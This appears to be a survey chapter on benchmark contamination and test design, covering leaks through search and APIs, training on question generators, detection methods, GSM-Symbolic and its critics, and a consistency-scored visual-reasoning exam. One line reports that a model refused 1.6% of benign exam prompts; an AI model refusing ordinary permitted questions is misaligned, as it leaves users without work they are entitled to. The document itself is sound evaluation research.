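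Running the test can also create new leaks, because some commercial websites turn each search query into a lasting public page. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's observation that agents' searches build up on the web this way, where later agents may find them. These pages may contain earlier guesses or partial versions of a question without giving the answer.

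Testing a model can leak the questions even if the model has no web access, because the tester has to send them to the company that runs it. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare this with the SAT, the American college admission test. A student remembers few of the questions afterwards, but the company can store all of them exactly.

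SimpleBench runs its questions five times on each model, so each model's maker receives every question, including the private ones. A maker may promise not to train on what customers send, but the tester cannot check. Truong and colleagues present this kind of leak as a risk but do not document a case of it.

A log of thirty hand-written questions reveals only those questions, but a log of a thousand generated ones reveals their template, which a developer could use to rebuild the generator.

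### Practising on the generator

There are about 75 million ways to remove six cubes from a 4 by 4 by 4 block. A developer who trains a model on a million random examples covers just over 1% of them. If a test question is also generated at random, it will therefore almost certainly not be an exact copy of a training example.

A cube has 48 rotations and mirror images, and none of them changes the surface area. About 47% of new test questions would therefore be rotated or mirrored copies of training questions. Even without such copies, the model has probably learned to count touching pairs after a million examples.

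The model's score would then be a misleading measure of spatial reasoning, and testing it on new questions from the same program would not reveal the problem.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how learning spreads within a benchmark by training Olmo 3 on worked solutions to half of the questions and then testing it on both halves. A program generates the puzzles in MuSR and ZebraLogic, while people wrote the exercises in MBPP. The last column gives the model's scores before and after training on a different test that they considered related.

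| Benchmark | Before training | Half it trained on | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (mysteries) | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| ZebraLogic (grid puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |

After training on half of the MuSR questions, the model improved as much on the unseen half as on the half used for training. On ZebraLogic, it improved a little over half as much on the unseen questions as on the ones used for training, and on MBPP it barely improved on the unseen questions. Leaked questions from a generated set also helped the model with other questions in that set, which leaked hand-written questions mostly did not.

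Three benchmarks and one small model are too few to give strong support for a general rule, and the MBPP scores were noisy. Some of the related tests also match their benchmarks more closely than others. The related test for ZebraLogic consists of school science questions, so its stable score is weak evidence about logic. The related test for MuSR is a much better match because it is also a set of detective stories, and training on MuSR did not improve scores on it.

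When the model trained on rewritten versions of the MBPP exercises instead of exact copies, its score on the unseen half rose to 53.6%, and its score on the related programming test rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on varied versions may therefore teach something more general than training on exact copies.

Keeping test puzzles private does not stop a model from becoming familiar with their format if the format is public. The ARC-AGI puzzles, run by the organisation ARC Prize, reach a model as grids of numbers, each of which stands for a colour. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think had named the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training had included plenty of ARC material, and that this was probably helping the model by an unknown amount.

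### Does puzzle practice carry over?

Training on a benchmark's generator would matter much less if it made a model better at reasoning in general, and several studies with program-generated puzzles support the view that it does. Stojanovski and colleagues found that training on logic tasks improved performance on graph problems by 9.1%, and training on games improved performance on algebra by 21.8%.

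The algebra result is odd because the same models did poorly at the games. Training also included a small reward for correctly formatted answers, so part of the gain may come from learning the format.

*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) also argues that puzzles teach general habits, such as guessing less, that help with unfamiliar mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) used a harder test. After training on puzzles and no mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 36% of a set of Olympiad-level problems at least once in 32 tries, up from 16% before the training. This is clear evidence of some transfer, but the measure is generous, since a problem counts as solved even if the model fails it 31 times.

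*PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained models on picture puzzles that involved jigsaws, fitting patches into images, or rotation. Training on one type improved performance on that type but made the models worse at the others. Training on a mixture improved performance on all three, but the paper found no reliable way to predict whether one skill would help another.

Transfer therefore happens sometimes, but testers cannot tell from a benchmark score whether it has. A model that scores 99% on a generated test such as SnorkelSpatial may have general spatial ability or may have been trained on that kind of question. Testing it on a related task that the generator cannot produce would help distinguish the two. For the cube generator, a tester could ask how many cubes touch the table, or which of four shapes would fill the hole.

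### What detection can establish

Finding a test question in the training data proves exposure, but failing to find it proves much less, because the search may not have been thorough enough. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for 28.4% of CodeForces problems when they examined only the closest match for each, and for 77.5% when they examined the closest hundred. They searched only 1% of the data from the main phase of training. Most developers publish no training data, so outsiders have to check for contamination by questioning the model.

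OpenAI's questioning could confirm that a model had seen the material but could not rule it out, because a model may learn from a task without being able to recite it from its ID alone. The questioning also did not measure how much exposure affected the score.

Weaker signals of contamination give very different estimates. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, in two ways. A web search found the wording and answer online for 13.8% of them. The other method hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked six models to fill it in. On average, it flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised.

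The higher figure is hard to believe. Its baseline is random guessing from a whole vocabulary, but anyone who understands a sentence can often supply its missing word. A wrong option also counted as recalled if the reply shared half its words. DeepSeek-R1 restored no word or option exactly and scored only 29.2% on a sample of ordinary four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. Results this poor from a strong reasoning model suggest that the test software was misreading its replies.

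Comparing old and new questions avoids some of these problems. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older Codeforces problems and none of ten recent ones. Chance cannot explain a difference that large, but the comparison assumes the two groups were equally hard.

None of these methods detects training on the generator. The test questions are new, so they don't turn up in a search of the training data and the model can't recite them. The model also scores about as well on a new batch from the same program. This is one reason nobody could settle whether GPT-4.5 had been trained on questions from the compass templates.

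### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is a marker string, a long random code that authors put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends strict use of these strings and password protection for published test files. Marker strings only work if developers cooperate and the code stays attached. Someone who retypes the cube question on a forum will leave the code out, and so will a program that paraphrases the question.

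Some companies write private versions of public tests. Imbue, an AI company, paid people to write new questions in the style of each public dataset it used. This keeps copies and paraphrases of the test questions out of the training data, but writing the questions is slow and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing the design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT works this way. But outsiders still could not check the answers, which is why FrontierMath's errors lasted so long.

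Private sets also require trust in whoever holds them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Many people then learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who contributed to it had not known this. Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, admitted that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that a separate set of problems would stay hidden from the company.

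Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. The released model was a different version and probably used less computing power per question, so this score does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement. People outside the two organisations could establish little about the dispute. Truong and colleagues warn of the same conflict of interest wherever a company runs a private test and sells services to the developers it ranks.

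NVIDIA's method turns existing questions into new ones that require the same ability, and a developer could do the same with just ten public questions from a hand-written set. The developer would then have a generator for similar questions, although it would only roughly imitate the habits of the person who wrote the set.

Replacing questions regularly limits how long a leak is useful, but scores from before and after a replacement are no longer comparable. By October 2026 Artificial Analysis had moved GPQA Diamond, the AIME 2025 contest problems and the original Humanity's Last Exam to a list of legacy tests.

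Testers of search agents can block pages that leak the benchmark, as Anthropic did, and publish the agents' logs so that others can look for more. Han and colleagues suggest testing these agents mainly on questions designed for searching, so that a looked-up answer isn't mistaken for evidence of reasoning. They also note that restricting access to a dataset on Hugging Face does little to prevent leaks, because anyone with permission to download it can upload a public copy.

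Replacing a generator's questions is easy but achieves little if a developer has already trained a model on questions from the same program. The generator's author has to change its rules instead. The cube program, for example, could add cubes to the block, give two views instead of coordinates, or ask for the volume of paint needed to cover the shape. Each change takes time to devise and check, much as a new hand-written question does.

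## Hand-written questions with variants

Once someone has written a seed question and checked its answer, making variants of it takes much less time than writing a new question from scratch. People, programs or language models can make the variants. Some variants change only the wording and keep the answer, while others change one condition so that the answer changes too.

The table shows the cube question as a seed, with one variant of each kind.

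| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | From a 3 by 3 by 3 block of unit cubes, someone removes the middle cube of the top face and one of the four cubes that touch it on that face. What is the surface area of the remaining solid? | 58 |
| Reworded | A baker glues 27 sugar cubes, each 1 cm wide, into one large cube, then breaks off the sugar cube at the centre of the front face and the one directly to its left. What is the surface area of what is left, in square centimetres? | 58 |
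| One condition changed | As in the seed, but the second cube comes from directly beneath the first. | 62 |

A model that recites 58 because it has seen the seed will get the changed version wrong.

Not every change is useful. Removing a third cube, another neighbour of the middle one on the top face, leaves the answer at 58, though it seems to make the question harder. The removal adds two squares, but its contact with the hole takes two away. Someone has to work out the answer to each variant before relying on it.

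### Credit for the whole group

Accuracy usually counts each question separately. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes a stricter rule for contrast sets, which are samples of questions very close to one original, each with its own correct answer. A model gets credit only if it answers every question in the set correctly, as with CondaQA's consistency score.

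Suppose two models each take a test with 100 groups of four questions. One gets three questions right in every group. The other gets all four right in 75 groups and none in the other 25. Both have an accuracy of 75%, but their consistency, the share of groups answered entirely correctly, is 0% for the first and 75% for the second. The first model has a weakness in every group, perhaps because it overlooks changed conditions, while the second can do three quarters of the tasks and not the rest. Group scoring also gives little credit for guessing. Random guesses on questions with four options are right 25% of the time, but they get all four questions right in only one group in 256 on average.

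The choice of variants determines what a group of questions can test. *The Ideal Benchmark*, a blog post on benchmark design, points out that a model that says a lamp is on a table may only know that lamps usually are, so a picture with the lamp under the table is more informative. The post recommends pairs that differ by the smallest change that should alter the answer. To test whether a model understands "a red ball in a black bin", for example, the second picture should also have a red ball, but outside the bin. If the second picture had no ball, the model would only have to notice that the ball was missing.

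### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test with variants, came from researchers mostly at Apple. They started with 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and turned each into a template, marking the names and numbers that could vary and setting conditions, such as divisibility, so that the answers stayed whole numbers. They drew 50 versions from each template, giving 5,000 questions, or 50 parallel tests of 100. People checked ten versions from every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

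Two other sets added one or two relevant clauses to each problem. Another set, called NoOp, added a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

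The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
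| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names affected the models' results less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training, and concluded that language models were probably copying reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

The statistical evidence for the smaller drops was weak. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that scores should vary between sets of 100 questions even if a model's ability stays the same. For a model that gets 79% right, chance would give a standard deviation of about 4 points. Gemma's was 3.0, so the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking was no larger than expected from chance.

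The same post compared each model's score on the original questions with its average on the new versions. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Two of those four exceptions may not be real, because the paper's results table lists the same scores and standard deviations on the new versions for the base and instruction-tuned models of both Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. On the original questions, the base and instruction-tuned scores differ by 17 points for Gemma and 13 for Llama, so the most likely explanation is a copying error.

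In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but they doubt that extensive testing would add much to the paper. Their doubt is reasonable for the overall pattern, because most models scored lower on the new versions. But with only 100 original questions, a real drop of five points in one model is hard to distinguish from chance.

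The new versions were also harder. One original problem has 62 toys, but its template draws totals between 100 and 500. By the post's estimate, Phi-3.5 mini would do all three sums correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop, although it comes from a single template.

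Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that treats versions of the same problem as related. They confirmed that the numbers in the new versions were larger overall. Scores changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, and in four of those the effect disappeared after accounting for the size of the numbers. When the models wrote code and left the arithmetic to Python, larger numbers no longer lowered their scores. Only two models seemed to be repeating patterns from training. The drops therefore had several causes, and a variant that changes the numbers tests arithmetic as well as memory.

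### Irrelevant clauses in 2026

The drop on NoOp was too large to be due to chance, and the critics agreed that it was real. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, reports a new version of the test from March 2026. Apple had not released its NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 added a distracting clause to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant.

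Only 117 clauses passed. One clause, that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, was rejected because it left two possible prices. Another, that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, was accepted because it doesn't change how many children there are.

On all 945 questions, the drop closely matched Apple's. On the 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, or about two questions at most. The post concludes that the models had made reasonable guesses about ambiguous wording, and describes the ordinary GSM-Symbolic questions as saturated.

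This is good evidence that newer models ignore plainly irrelevant clauses, but it does not fully explain Apple's result. The audit may have removed the more tempting clauses along with the unfair ones. A second auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, although the drop was also close to zero on those. At least one of Apple's examples is fair, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

### Humanity's First Exam

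Google DeepMind's exam applies the mixed design to much newer models. Kelly (2026) announced it on 24 November in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, and the questions are meant to be easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had shared on social media, sorted them into 23 skills, and wrote new seeds for each. A seed had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising when a leading model gets it wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. This filter is much looser than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. If each attempt had an independent 95% chance of being correct, a question would still pass the filter 64% of the time.

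The writers then made four variants of each seed, and each variant also had to cause at least one failure in a panel of seven models. The variants test the same skill as the seed but often have a different answer. In one group, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants use other pictures and ask about the third letters, the vowels or the second consonants. Each variant differs from its seed by more than a minimal change, so a failure doesn't identify which condition the model missed.

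This process gave 315 groups of five prompts. Four people attempted each seed with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and 64 groups were removed because fewer than three of them got the seed right. A quality audit removed another 115 groups. The writers then dropped one variant from each remaining group, which left 136 groups of four, or 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image.

### How the exam measures consistency

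Each model answers every prompt six times, without tools. Suppose it is right c times out of n = 6. The exam then asks what would happen if someone drew k of those six attempts at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The first formula gives the chance that at least one of the k attempts is right, and the second gives the chance that all of them are. When k is 1, both equal c/n, the ordinary score. The table shows the results for k = 4.

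| Correct attempts out of 6 | Ordinary score | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The group versions combine the four prompts in a group, numbered j = 1 to 4:

group pass@4 = 1 − Π (1 − pass@4 for prompt j)

group pass^4 = Π (pass^4 for prompt j)

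The symbol Π means the product of the four values. Group pass@4 is the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, four on each prompt, and group pass^4 is the chance that all 16 succeed. Kelly and colleagues call a group a family, so they call the difference between these two chances the Family Reliability Gap. They average each measure over all 136 groups.

Isolated mistakes lower the strict measure sharply. If a model gets 23 of its 24 attempts on a group right, its ordinary score is 96%, but its group pass^4 is 33%.

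### Results for 18 models

The table gives the top five models, whose group pass^4 averaged 85.8%, and three others.

| Model | Ordinary score | pass@4 | pass^4 | Group pass@4 | Group pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 83.4% |
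| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The strict score, group pass^4, widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Much of the increase comes from small error rates adding up over 16 attempts. The margins of error grow too, but less than the gap does, so the strict score separates these two models more clearly. It also counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

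The near-perfect group pass@4 scores do not support Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve a prompt and mostly fail because they don't use it consistently. A model that always failed one prompt in every group and always solved the other three would score 100%. On single prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are almost the same, so it nearly always solved a prompt on every attempt or on none. It never solved about 11 of the 544 prompts, and retrying would not have helped. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is erratic, with a pass@4 of 83.6% and a pass^4 of 52.6%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in group pass^4 came from prompts that the model got wrong all six times.

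Failing one prompt was a weak predictor of whether a model would fail the others in its group. If failures were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 of 93.8% on single prompts would give 77.4% for groups of four, close to the actual 80.5%. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any failure had only one failed prompt, so a single question per skill would have missed many of the failures. Because results within a group are only weakly related, the variants also add more precision than reworded questions usually do.

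About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, according to a model that classified them. Another 8% came from answering the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle in which a key condition had changed. Extra reasoning helped mainly with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon used low instead of high reasoning effort, its group pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

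Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds a similar gap between pass@k and pass^k in AI agents. It reports that over 24 months of new models, the agents' accuracy rose steadily while their reliability improved only a little.

### How consistent are people?

The exam has no human score for consistency. On the 136 final seeds, people were right 90.8% of the time, but that figure is inflated because the exam kept only seeds that at least three of the four people had solved. The top five models were therefore more accurate on a single attempt than a person working alone without a calculator. If people's errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 prompts in a row right only 21% of the time. Their errors are probably not independent, but the exam provides no evidence that people would score above 85.8%.

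People were most accurate on vision questions, where models were weakest, and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions, where models were strongest. Users may therefore find a model's mistakes in reading pictures more surprising than its average score would suggest.

### Memorised seeds and faulty variants

Variants can expose a memorised seed, because a model that has seen the original should do better on it than on equally hard variants. GSM-Symbolic was meant to work this way, but its larger numbers made the comparison unfair. In Humanity's First Exam, the top 12 models' scores on seeds and variants differed by at most 4.5 points, as expected for unpublished seeds. Google has now released 28 of the groups and kept 108 private. The two sets currently rank models almost identically, so a model that later does much better on the public groups has probably trained on them.

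This check fails if a developer trains on variants of the same kind or on the private prompts its model received during the test.

Making variants also introduces errors. The audit removed 115 of 251 groups (46%) because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, marking problems or variants that no longer followed the seed's logic. Some faults may remain in the groups that passed. In one spatial group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together had only 11 failures. That variant may be harder, but if the models mostly gave the same wrong answer, its answer key is worth checking again.

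Wrong answer keys lower scores more when a model must get every prompt in a group right. If 2% of prompts had wrong keys that no model matched, and these were spread at random, a perfect model would score 98% on single prompts and about 92% on groups of four.

Variants cannot make up for a narrow choice of seed questions. The exam targets failures that would seem absurd, so its scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday requests. Its 544 prompts come from 136 ideas, only two of which test logical deduction. Quality checks removed every question group for three of the 23 planned skills, including calendar arithmetic, so the exam does not test them.
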